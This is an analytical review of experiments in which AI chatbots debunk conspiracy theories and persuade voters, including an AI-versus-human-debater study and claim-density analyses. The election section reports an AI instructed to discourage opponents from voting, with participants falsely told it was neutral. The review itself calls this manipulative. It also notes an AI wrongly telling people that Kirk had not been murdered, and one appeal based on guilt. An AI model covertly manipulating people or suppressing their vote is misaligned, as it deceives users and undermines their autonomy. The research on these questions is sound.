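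The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis from the raw data and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

In their September 2026 correction files, Costello and colleagues counted 2,044 believers who rated their theory both before and after the conversation. The original abstract gave 2,190. The screened samples contain 2,094 people, 50 of whom lacked one or both ratings. The corrected analysis also calculates the standard errors, and therefore the confidence intervals, differently from the way the manuscript described. The effects in points may differ slightly from those in the 2024 manuscript. The authors call the corrected tables final, but it is unclear whether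 *Science* has accepted them as a formal correction.

A new experiment is a stronger test than recalculating the results from the same data, because mistakes in the original code can't affect it. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments there. His report is more reassuring because he is not one of the paper's authors, but it doesn't include effect sizes, so it doesn't show how closely the results agree. The original team's *Just the Facts* experiments also found the effect in new participants.

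Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from a website the researchers had set up for the public to try the chatbot. His analysis, which he calls a replication, is much weaker evidence than a new experiment. The site did not assign visitors at random and had no control group. Most of the more than 30,000 visitors left before finishing, and about a third of respondents asked the researchers not to use their data.

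Of the visitors he could analyze, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change their rating and 17% became more certain. The visitors were mostly highly educated Democrats, and some probably came to tease the chatbot. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9%, was 100 both before and after. Another 6% gave 0 both times, so they had never believed the theory they typed in. Without a control group, we can't tell how many of the 17% became more certain because of the AI.

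### Prejudice, vaccines and climate change

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test because they come with hostility towards Jews. In a preregistered experiment, 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory were randomly assigned to a debunking conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to one of two control conditions. The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief in the theory. It also improved views of Jews among participants who had initially viewed them unfavorably. This second result concerns an attitude, but it is reasonable for hostility to weaken if it rested partly on a false claim that people now believe less.

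Researchers have also used this method on more ordinary beliefs than secret plots. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report that conversations tailored to people's reasons for denying election results reduced inaccurate beliefs. In their list *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello include a working paper on parents' concerns about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, and another on climate change skepticism and inaction. They describe the vaccine conversations as effective.

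Debunking doesn't fully fit vaccine hesitancy or inaction on climate change. A parent may hold a false belief about a vaccine's side effects, which evidence can correct, but may also be weighing a small risk to their child against a distant benefit. Inaction on climate change is a behavior rather than a belief, and someone can accept everything climate scientists say and still decide not to give up flying.

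### Conspiracy theories about events that have just happened

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested whether debunking by a language model still worked after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A model can draw on decades of debunking about the moon landings and the September 11 attacks, but it has almost nothing to draw on in the days after a shooting.

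The Trump study began three days after the shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. It had 789 participants, 472 of whom held a conspiratorial belief about the event. The Kirk study began six days after his death and had 1,982 participants, including 1,042 believers. The researchers preregistered the main analyses only for the Kirk study. They assigned half of the participants to a debunking conversation with Google's Gemini, a quarter to a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter to a chat about cats and dogs. The conversations lasted just under seven minutes on average.

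| Effect of the debunking conversation | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the person's own theory, against the unrelated chat | −7.0 points | −7.5 points |
| Belief in the person's own theory, against the fact list | −5.6 points | −6.5 points |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy, against the unrelated chat | −7.0 points | −7.5 points |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy, against the fact list | −3.2 points (not significant) | −5.9 points |
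| Trust in the official explanation, against the unrelated chat | +2.4 points (not significant) | +5.1 points |

Reading a list of 15 facts seems to have reduced people's belief in their own theories by only about one point, compared with about seven points for talking to the AI. This suggests that people didn't simply lack the facts. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, which covered the paper's publication in the journal *PNAS* in late 2026, repeats Cornell University's claim that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. Because the fact sheet's effect was so small, a slight error in measuring it would change that ratio a lot. The difference of around six points is a safer number to use.

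The effects are about half as large as in the 2024 experiments. The AI had fewer facts to work with, but the effects may also be smaller because the researchers included people whose written answers were only possibly conspiratorial. In the Trump study, this group rated the statement that there was a cover-up 48.5 on average, so their ratings had less room to fall than those of believers selected for ratings above 50.

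The researchers used a language model to sort the AI's sentences by strategy and compared the results with those from earlier conversations about well-known theories. After the Trump shooting, the AI relied on facts and reasoning 9.7 percentage points less. It more often emphasized what was not yet known, asked open-ended questions and recommended credible sources. In the Kirk conversations, where more information was available, it argued much as it did against older theories, except that it talked more about the harm conspiracy theories do.

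The AI also made a serious mistake in 34 of the Kirk conversations by telling people that Kirk had not been murdered, perhaps because its training data ended before his death. Only seven of those conversations were with otherwise eligible believers, and leaving them out didn't substantively change the immediate results.

### The psychological needs of believers

In Science News, the psychologist Robbie Sutton objected that most participants in the 2024 experiments still believed their conspiracy theory afterwards, and that whatever psychological needs had drawn them to it remained. The first study's results support his first objection, since more than 70% of the debunking group stayed at or above the midpoint of the belief scale after one conversation.

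Whether this counts against the method depends on what one conversation should achieve. Someone who has spent years collecting evidence for a theory may be right not to abandon it within eight minutes, even if the theory is false. A moderate drop in confidence could be a careful person's response to hearing good counterarguments for the first time. It could also be the most that evidence can achieve because a psychological need for the belief prevents any further drop.

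In the 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues noted that the AI mainly offered evidence and other explanations for the events, and did little to meet anyone's need for control or certainty. If such needs were the main reason people held these beliefs, the conversations should have had almost no effect. They concluded that many believers simply hadn't heard good enough counterevidence. Their later experiments, which tested different parts of the conversation, also suggest that facts change people's minds. But the researchers allowed that needs may still partly explain why people adopt and keep conspiracy theories.

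Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, and it was still lower two months later. If people still had a need for control that one theory no longer met, they might be expected to turn to another. This spillover is therefore evidence against simple substitution, although a list of 15 popular theories can't capture everything that might replace an old one. But people's beliefs changed least when their theory mattered most to them, as Sutton's view would predict. The experiments didn't measure the needs themselves, so both sides can explain most of the data.

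### Accuracy and autonomy

For most of the theories in these studies, a lower rating is more accurate. But the AI's task was to lower belief in whatever theory the person named, and some of those theories were true. In the 2024 experiments, about 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy such as MK Ultra, a program of mind-control experiments by the CIA. Belief in these theories didn't fall significantly. The estimated change was a rise of 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The effect also differed significantly from the effect on other theories. This is weak evidence that the AI was less able to talk people out of true beliefs, since the group had only about 25 people.

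Claims that might be true are a bigger problem. When Dollman raised the theory that the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory leak, he found the chatbot rather evasive. He then used another version of the site, for beliefs that experts dispute, to discuss a claim about the health benefits of ketogenic diets. He was only 55% confident in the claim, but the chatbot argued as though it were ridiculous and he were sure of it. He suggests replacing DebunkBot with a "CalibrationBot", which would try to bring people's confidence to the level the evidence supports.

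His suggestion matters because confidence in a theory can fall too far. If the evidence justifies 50% confidence, a person who falls from 90% to 70% has cut their error from 40 points to 20, but a person who falls from 55% to 35% has tripled theirs, from 5 points to 15. The researcher records both as successful reductions of 20 points.

It matters which arguments produced a belief, even when the belief is accurate. Most of the AI's arguments concerned evidence, but some did not. In the conversations about recent shootings, for example, the AI wrote, "Focusing on unfounded theories disrespects the victims and their families." That may be a good reason to keep a theory to oneself, but it doesn't affect whether the theory is true. Someone who lowered their rating because of it would have responded to guilt, one of the tactics Irving used on Tonya.

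The role of trust is harder to judge. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, perhaps because they considered its evidence with a more open mind or because they simply took its word. Taking its word would have been reasonably safe in the 2024 experiments, where a professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the AI's claims as true, but it could have misled them if the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory.

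After an AI led them to doubt a conspiracy theory, participants were more inclined to ignore people who believed it. This protects them from bad arguments if the AI was right, but it can make their new belief harder to correct if the AI was wrong, because they will be avoiding some of the people most likely to point out the error.

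## Experiments that argue for candidates and policies

Researchers can't judge a change in someone's vote by whether it brought them closer to the truth, the way they usually can when an AI argues against a conspiracy theory. David Rand, who worked on both the debunking and the election experiments, told Scientific American that the results went against the prevailing view that it is exceedingly difficult to change people's minds about politics.

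### Four votes in three countries

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, the largest on the 2024 US presidential election. In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Donald Trump). The researchers randomly assigned which candidate the AI would argue for and whether the conversation would be about policy or the candidates' personal qualities. Participants chose the issue or quality that mattered most to them from a list of 19 and explained their views in writing. The AI received these answers, could search the internet, and exchanged three rounds of messages with each person.

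This experiment compared people who talked with a pro-Trump AI to people who talked with a pro-Harris AI, with no neutral conversation group. The first group ended 2.9 points closer to Trump. Because the two AIs argued for opposing candidates, this gap is roughly the sum of their effects, or about 1.5 points each if they were equally persuasive. The gap was about 4 points for conversations about policy and 2 for conversations about personal qualities.

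In 2025, the researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians before the federal election between Mark Carney's Liberals and Pierre Poilievre's Conservatives, and with 2,118 Poles before the presidential election between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. All these conversations were about policy. The table shows the gaps between people who talked with AIs arguing for opposite sides. The figures for Canada and Poland cover only conversations in which the AI had its standard instructions.

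| Election | People compared | Gap in preference (95% confidence interval) | Gap in the share intending to vote for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 523 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

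The choice of model made no detectable difference in Canada, where the researchers used versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Llama, or in Poland, where they used GPT and DeepSeek.

The fourth experiment had 501 participants and concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among people with moderate views, those who talked with an AI arguing for "yes" ended 22.7 points more favorable than those who talked with an AI arguing for "no". People with strong views talked either with an AI that argued against their view or with a control AI. Compared with the control, the opposing AI moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards "yes" and strong supporters 5.6 points towards "no". The estimate for strong opponents is imprecise (6.0 to 23.7) because there were only 99 of them.

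The moderate group's views on legalizing drugs in general also differed by 8.9 points after the conversations, but their views on cannabis didn't differ detectably. This suggests they were responding to what the AI told them about psychedelics and similar drugs, since people who had merely become more agreeable would probably have shifted on cannabis too.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the US effect was smaller because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. Their regressions fit this explanation: people's initial preferences and which conversation they had together accounted for 94% of the variation in final preferences in the US, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. But the countries also differ in their party systems and in how polarized their voters are, and three elections are too few to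 separate these causes.

### Supporters, opponents and turnout

In all three countries, preferences moved more among people who had opposed the AI's candidate at the start, partly because many participants began at 0 or 100, which left opponents more room to move. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that voters moved towards the candidate they liked less.

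The AI in the US experiment also had instructions to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to. After talking with an AI that supported their candidate, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher on a 0–100 scale, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher. The median starting answer was already 100, so most people could not give a higher one. The attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect.

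The effects on turnout were less consistent elsewhere. In Canada, the AI had no significant overall effect on supporters' likelihood of voting. In Poland, the standard pro-Trzaskowski AI raised that likelihood by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters compared with the opposing AI, but the pro-Nawrocki AI had no such effect among Nawrocki's supporters.

A person who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale will still vote the same way, so the researchers also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. Among Americans who talked with the pro-Harris AI, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. The pro-Trump AI raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points. These increases were about as large among supporters as among opponents, perhaps because the AI won over some opponents and persuaded some hesitant supporters to vote. In Canada, the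 standard AIs added 5.0 percentage points to Carney's share and 7.2 points to Poilievre's.

Trying to keep someone from voting is harder to defend than arguing for a candidate, and the American participants didn't know the AI might do either. The researchers told them that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. Participants learned only in the debriefing that the AI had instructions to change their preference and their interest in voting. Nature Asia, however, says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. If hidden influence is manipulation, the American conversations were manipulative even where they had no effect.

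### Comparison with campaign advertisements

Political scientists have long found that advertisements do little to change votes in presidential elections, and Lin and colleagues compare their results with this finding. The comparison became more modest during peer review, as shown by the referees' reports and authors' replies that *Nature* published in the *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* peer review file. The authors conceded that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US. One referee still wanted them to soften their claim that the conversations were "meaningfully more persuasive".

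These results are difficult to compare with those of advertising experiments, partly because the two kinds of study compare different groups. An advertising experiment normally compares people who saw an advertisement with people who saw something unrelated. The 2.9-point gap in the US is between two groups that heard opposing arguments, so a fair comparison would start from about half that gap.

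It also leaves out how many people each method can reach. An advertisement can play while someone waits for a program to continue, but a conversation requires someone willing to type replies for several minutes. If a chatbot moved each user by 3 points but only 1% of voters talked to it, it would shift the average voter by 0.03 points. An advertisement that moved each viewer by 0.3 points and reached half of all voters would shift the average voter by 0.15 points, five times as much. The participants were paid to talk, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that getting voters, especially the opponents who responded most, to choose such a conversation would be a major challenge.

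### The referees' other objections

One referee objected that the researchers had tested many outcomes, so some significant results were likely to be flukes. The researchers first replied that no correction was necessary because they had registered their main hypotheses in advance. When the referee pressed the point, they added q-values, which limit the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results, and their conclusions stayed the same. The correction matters more for weaker findings, such as differences between subgroups, than for the main US result, which was never in much doubt.

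Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, signed their reports and later wrote *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, *Nature*'s commentary on the paper. They pointed out that on a single scale from Harris to Trump, a rating of 50 could mean liking both candidates, disliking both or not caring. The authors answered that the question about how people would vote, which allowed a third candidate or no vote, gave similar results.

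Nai and Vargiu also doubted that the AI's politeness and reliance on facts revealed much, since its instructions had asked for both. In response, the researchers had some Polish participants talk to an AI that had been given no advice on how to persuade. It told fewer stories but otherwise used much the same approach, and was about as persuasive.

Another objection was that nobody had measured real behavior. The researchers debriefed participants before election day so that the experiment wouldn't change how they voted. This was responsible, but it means the study can't show whether an AI that campaigned without a debriefing would change votes.

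Another referee thought that the paper's warning of a grave threat to democracy didn't fit its evidence of polite and fairly accurate conversations. The referee added that voters also get information from cable news, social media and ill-informed relatives, so the results might be mildly reassuring. The authors replaced "threat" with more neutral wording.

### AI against laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

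*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026 and later revised, tested whether a skilled person could persuade as well as an AI in the same kind of conversation, which a comparison with advertisements can't show. British participants rated one of ten policy positions, then exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

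The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. To find talented amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the best tenth. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters also voted on which positions to argue for, and everyone else, including the AI, had to argue for the same ones.

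| Persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation for persuasiveness | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
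| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8.50 per conversation for persuasiveness | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In every row, the last two columns add up to the AI's effect, which is about 13 points. The debaters achieved nearly two-thirds of this effect and random laypeople a little over a third, so skill and preparation helped.

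The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practice against the AI, read its instructions, check how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

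The AI led the debaters by 6.0 points in the study before coaching and by 4.1 in the study after it. The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in the same study, while the table uses the AI's average over all the policy studies. The debaters improved by about one point, so roughly half of the apparent narrowing seems to come from a lower estimate for the AI in the second study. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

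There was also no evidence that any individual matched the AI. The best human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's average in the first two studies. The AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

The AI's advantage over humans was largest with people who disagreed at the start. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of humans. Some people would probably have crossed the midpoint after an unrelated chat, as a few did in the debunking studies, so the AI didn't cause all of these conversions. The difference of 16.5 percentage points between the AI and humans is better evidence of how much the AI added.

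The format may have favored the AI. Debaters and canvassers normally speak, but here they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't start writing until the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might do better. The results therefore show that these models beat skilled people at text conversations with strangers, but leave open whether a chatbot would beat a canvasser who speaks to voters at the door.

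### Judging a change of attitude

In Massachusetts, random assignment determined which AI people with moderate views talked to, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart. If they moved in opposite directions, at most one group can have moved towards the right answer, supposing there is one. Yet everyone may have reasoned sensibly, just as two sensible juries could reach different verdicts if one heard only the prosecution and the other only the defense. Jurors know what a prosecutor's job is and can allow for it, but the Americans who talked about Harris and Trump had been told that their AI was neutral.

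Even a listener who heard both sides would have to weigh them. Suppose two voters learn, correctly, that a psychedelic drug may help some people with depression and may harm others. One decides that the benefit justifies legalization, and the other disagrees. A fact-checker can confirm what they heard, but not how much each consideration should count. Two of the six questions drawn from the accounts of manipulation and autonomy are therefore much less useful here: whether the belief became more accurate, and whether the method favors the true side. If nobody can establish that the outcome was good, it can't make up for a bad process. Judging the persuasion then depends more on whether the AI's claims were true, whether people knew its purpose, and whether they would stand by the change later.

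People who change their minds about a candidate after talking to a chatbot also have only until they vote to reconsider, whereas someone misled about the moon landing can drop the belief at any time. Lin and colleagues debriefed participants before election day, which gave them time to reconsider.

### Whether it matters that AI beats skilled humans

One worry is that the speaker and the listener are no longer roughly equal. A voter may know the subject as well as a canvasser does, but an AI can produce an answer in under a second to almost anything the voter raises. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). Champion debaters are also scarce and can refuse a job, while a campaign with access to a capable model could run thousands of conversations at once.

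In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe two ways AI persuasion could concentrate power. Wealthy campaigns, companies or governments might get better systems than their rivals, and so win arguments where they have the weaker case. Even if everyone had the same systems, the developers could decide which positions their models argue for.

There is also a good case that AI can be more persuasive than humans without threatening autonomy. Few people would say that a debater manipulates an audience simply by being better than the other debaters. People who assess reasons well should change their minds more when they hear more good reasons, and the AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much information it gives. Cheap access to a skilled advocate could also help a small charity or local campaign compete with richer opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues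 argue that an AI's effect on how well informed people are depends on what it replaces, which is often a misleading leaflet.

This second argument relies on persuasive arguments also being good ones. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the democratic ideal of the "unforced force of the better argument" works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Participants in these experiments heard one position per conversation, and the researchers measured how far the arguments moved them, not how good the arguments were. Debaters also train to argue for whichever side they are given.

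An AI's advantage over human persuaders is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular conversation respected the listener. The advantage matters more over a whole campaign, because if only one side can afford the better persuader, voters will hear a weaker case for the other side, however carefully they think about each conversation.

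## Experiments that vary one part of the conversation

An AI that changes someone's mind offers facts, tells stories, responds to what the person has written, and can produce a long reply in under a second. Comparing such a conversation with one about an unrelated topic, such as cats, measures the combined effect of all these features. To find out which ones matter, researchers randomly assign people to conversations that differ in one respect.

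### The largest study

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political positions. The experiments had 42,357 different participants, or 76,977 when people who took part more than once are counted each time. The positions came partly from the polling firm YouGov's list of topics and partly from GPT-4o, which wrote equal numbers of liberal and conservative ones, and the researchers then removed unclear ones by hand.

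For each persuasive conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model, its strategy and whether it had information about the participant. In the later experiments, they also randomly assigned whether the model had extra post-training (training after it has learned from text) to make it more persuasive. The same conversations could therefore be used for several comparisons.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
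|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Post-training to select persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Post-training to imitate persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 points (not significant) |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |
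| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 points |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 points |

Larger models were more persuasive. The clearest evidence comes from open models of different sizes that the researchers post-trained in the same way, where each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed methods, size had no reliable effect (0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, which is probably the same size. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger, moved it by 10.5 and 9.1. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between the two versions therefore added more than the 3.2 points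 the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made no detectable difference. Using a second model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive worked better. This method made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of that size themselves, without a large developer's safeguards.

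### Personal information and persuasive strategies

Much of the worry about political persuasion by AI concerns personalization, in which a campaign fits its message to what it knows about each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons. In the later experiments, they also gave the models the participant's age, gender, education, party and political ideology. Personalization added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method of personalizing added more than one point.

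In this experiment, giving the AI information about a person in advance made it only very slightly more persuasive. Even without that information, the AI could respond to whatever the person wrote during the conversation, so the experiment did not test whether an AI could ignore people's objections and still persuade them.

Besides the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the eight strategies were:

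- giving many facts and pieces of evidence
- telling stories
- describing how many other people agree
- appealing to the listener's moral values
- deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing
- using techniques from British parliamentary debates
- choosing freely among all of these

The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction, even though human canvassers have used deep canvassing successfully. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these methods might work better when people use them than when an AI does, for example because listeners think an AI has less empathy.

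Conversations were more persuasive than written messages, but the 200-word messages still had effects of 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. These messages take about a minute to read and produced about two-thirds of the conversations' effect. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they had room for much more material. The extra three points or so could have come from that material, from the exchange itself, or from both.

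Finally, the researchers estimated how far someone could shift opinion by combining the most effective features. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasive effect, leaving those conversations' own results out of the predictions. Opinion moved by 15.9 points in these conversations, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

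### Counting claims

If facts persuade people, conversations with more facts should have larger effects. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in one conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract these claims from about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

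Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but the interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were so few strategies to compare. In a separate analysis of all the randomized conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

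The most persuasive combinations also produced more claims: 22.5 per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would account for about five of the 6.5 additional points of persuasion.

The number of claims explains the post-training results less well. Selecting persuasive replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. Perhaps the first few claims matter far more than later ones, or perhaps the selected replies were also better in ways the count doesn't capture.

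Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims. Telling an AI to use facts may also change its tone, the length of its replies and how confident it seems. To show that the facts themselves change beliefs, researchers have to remove them while keeping as much of the rest as possible.

### Debunking without evidence

In the first study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues compared the standard debunking conversation with seven variations. The participants were 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

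| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 points |
| The AI's instructions are to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 points |
| Participants read that the exchange is a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants read that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants rate the belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 points |
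| The sentence that participants rate leaves out their evidence | 13.3 points |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Removing evidence and argument was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, 5.7% of people who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version. Some of the 3.8-point fall in belief in this group may not be due to persuasion, since belief also falls slightly in control groups.

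Belief fell just as much in the version with the shortened sentence, which stated only the theory. This version tested whether lower ratings reflected less belief in the theory itself. In the standard procedure, the sentence that people rate often includes their own evidence, so someone might lower their rating because one piece of it was wrong and still believe the theory.

The other differences in the table are too small to interpret. With about 130 people in most groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. It can therefore rule out that the debunking effect depends mainly on, for example, participants thinking the AI is neutral, but it could easily have missed a loss of two or three points.

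In the version without facts, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims and first responders of September 11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. When asked to inform rather than persuade, the AI gave about as much evidence as in the standard version but made much less effort to build rapport. Belief fell as much in both versions.

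An analysis of four of the versions gave similar results. Belief fell more when the AI's first message relied more on evidence and rebuttals or on credible sources. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no detectable difference. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI may write a different kind of message to people who are easier to persuade. When participants whose belief had fallen explained why, they mostly mentioned the AI's evidence and logic, and few mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness.

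The researchers removed more than facts. They stopped the AI from using evidence, counterarguments and reasoning together, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that sources and precise details disappeared as well. The study therefore doesn't show whether a good argument with no new facts would have worked.

### One message instead of a conversation

The second study, which used a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether changing people's beliefs requires a conversation. People in one group received a single message that answered the reasons they had given, but they could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after the full conversation and 1.4 in the control group. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message kept 79% of the full effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%, so the conversation may have added a fifth of the effect or nothing.

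A message written for one person evidently produces much of the effect. In the study of political assassinations described earlier, a list of 15 checked facts reduced people's belief in their own theories by only about one point. The two results come from different studies, but the contrast suggests that facts are far more effective when they address the person's own reasons. This is consistent with the small effect of personalization in politics, because there the extra information was mostly about who the person was, and every participant could raise objections in the conversation.

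The short-reply version is also hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion depends simply on the number of claims. It cut the AI's replies from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation and the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7. At the rate from the political study, removing 8.5 claims should have made the fall in belief about 2.6 points smaller. Instead, belief fell slightly more than in the standard version, and the interval for the difference (−1.5 to 6.9) excludes a fall 2.6 points smaller.

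The two studies counted claims with different models and measured different things, so the comparison is rough. A conspiracy theory may also rest on two or three observations, so one good answer to each may be enough, whereas an opinion on tax or immigration can depend on dozens of considerations, and each new one could shift it a little.

### An AI that writes at human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also tested the effect of the amount of information. Champion debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds each, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

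The delay was simple to add, but the models kept missing the target length. The researchers therefore reset the instruction every day according to this formula:

new target = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

If the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI averaged 57 in the first 40% of the conversations, the AI's target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 57) ÷ 0.6, or 47 words. The AI's final average was 55 words, and its replies took 92 seconds.

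With these limits, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters shrank to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the slower AI had about as many turns as before, so people leaving early doesn't explain the loss of persuasion.

With the limits in place, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also reports listeners' ratings of the conversations on 0–100 scales. Ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much listeners had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven. This suggests that the limits mainly reduced how much information people got from the conversation.

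Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 5 to 10 counts as much as one from 20 to 40. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from chance.

But the slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, even though it made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or only 1.6 claims, which implies that they made between four and five per conversation. Either the debaters' claims were better, or they did something else that worked, such as choosing which objection to answer. Across the whole sample, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the interval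 just includes zero (−0.1 to 3.0).

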